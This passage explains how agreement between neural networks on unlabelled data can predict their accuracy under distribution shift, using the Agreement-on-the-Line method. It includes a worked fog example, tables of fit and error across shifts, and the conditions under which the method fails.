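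Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to get an actual estimate of accuracy from disagreement. Earlier work had shown that, for many shifts, networks' accuracies on familiar and shifted data fall along a straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement between pairs of networks in the same way and found that it often followed nearly the same line:

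$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar})+b .$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The same a and b apply whether "shifted" and "familiar" stand for accuracies or agreement rates. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user can find a and b from unlabelled images and then apply them to a network's known accuracy on familiar data.

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on ordinary images has a transformed accuracy of 1.645. The line converts this to 1.192, which is a predicted accuracy of 88.3% on the foggy images. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

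The next table shows how well the lines fit and how far, on average, the predictions of a refined version of this method were from the true accuracies.

| Shift | R², accuracy line | R², agreement line | Prediction error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.45 |
| New photographs for ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 |
| New photographs for CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 |
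| Satellite images of other times and regions | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 |
| Tissue slides from another source | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 |

The method did worst on the wildlife photographs and tissue slides, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely. A user could have anticipated this, because checking how well a line fits agreement requires no labels. There was less warning on CIFAR-10.2, where both lines fitted almost perfectly but had different slopes, at 0.768 and 0.839.

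The lines matter because raw agreement is a much poorer estimate of accuracy. Using the agreement rate itself as the estimate gave average errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points across ten shifts. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that this research has not established when independently trained models will agree. The matching slopes also seem to be specific to neural networks, since Baek and colleagues did not find them in random forests or several other kinds of model.

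The method fails when the networks are too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested groups of models fine-tuned from the same foundation model. The models in each group differed in the random starting weights of their last layer, the order of their training data, or which tenth of the data they saw. Only varying the starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the predicted accuracy had an average relative error of 15% with different starting weights, 37% with different data orders, and 36% with different subsets.

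Models in the less varied groups kept agreeing under shift while their accuracy fell, so using their agreement to judge the harm from the shift would underestimate it. For networks trained from scratch, any of the three sources of variation was enough to avoid this problem. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also cautions that neither the accuracy line nor the agreement line holds under every kind of shift.

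This is consistent with the identity for ensembles, which links more disagreement to a more accurate average only when the members' accuracy is held fixed. A shift usually makes the members less accurate as well as less alike, and the extra benefit of averaging may not make up for their larger errors.

Disagreement also measures the level of uncertainty rather than its dispersion. If anything, these results suggest that a rise in average σ on new data is a warning of lower accuracy.

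### How the measures compare

The classifier measures did less well in an independent test. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting performance, including the nuclear norm, the feature dispersion score and agreement, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Much of the earlier evidence comes from corrupted images, so even these measures may be less dependable in practice than their best correlations suggest.

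| Quantity | What varies | Link with accuracy | Where the link broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class dispersity | The predicted classes across a test set | More spread, higher accuracy, if the true classes are balanced | Reversed when comparing models on iWildCam and ImageNet-A |
| Feature dispersion score | The positions of the predicted classes in feature space | More spread, higher accuracy | Adversarial examples |
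| Representation dispersion | The directions of a language model's vectors for different texts | More spread, more right answers, within one model | Comparisons between models of different sizes |
| Disagreement between networks | The answers of different networks to the same input | More spread, lower accuracy | Networks that are too alike, and some natural shifts |
| Cv | The predicted uncertainties σ across inputs | None established | No direct test |
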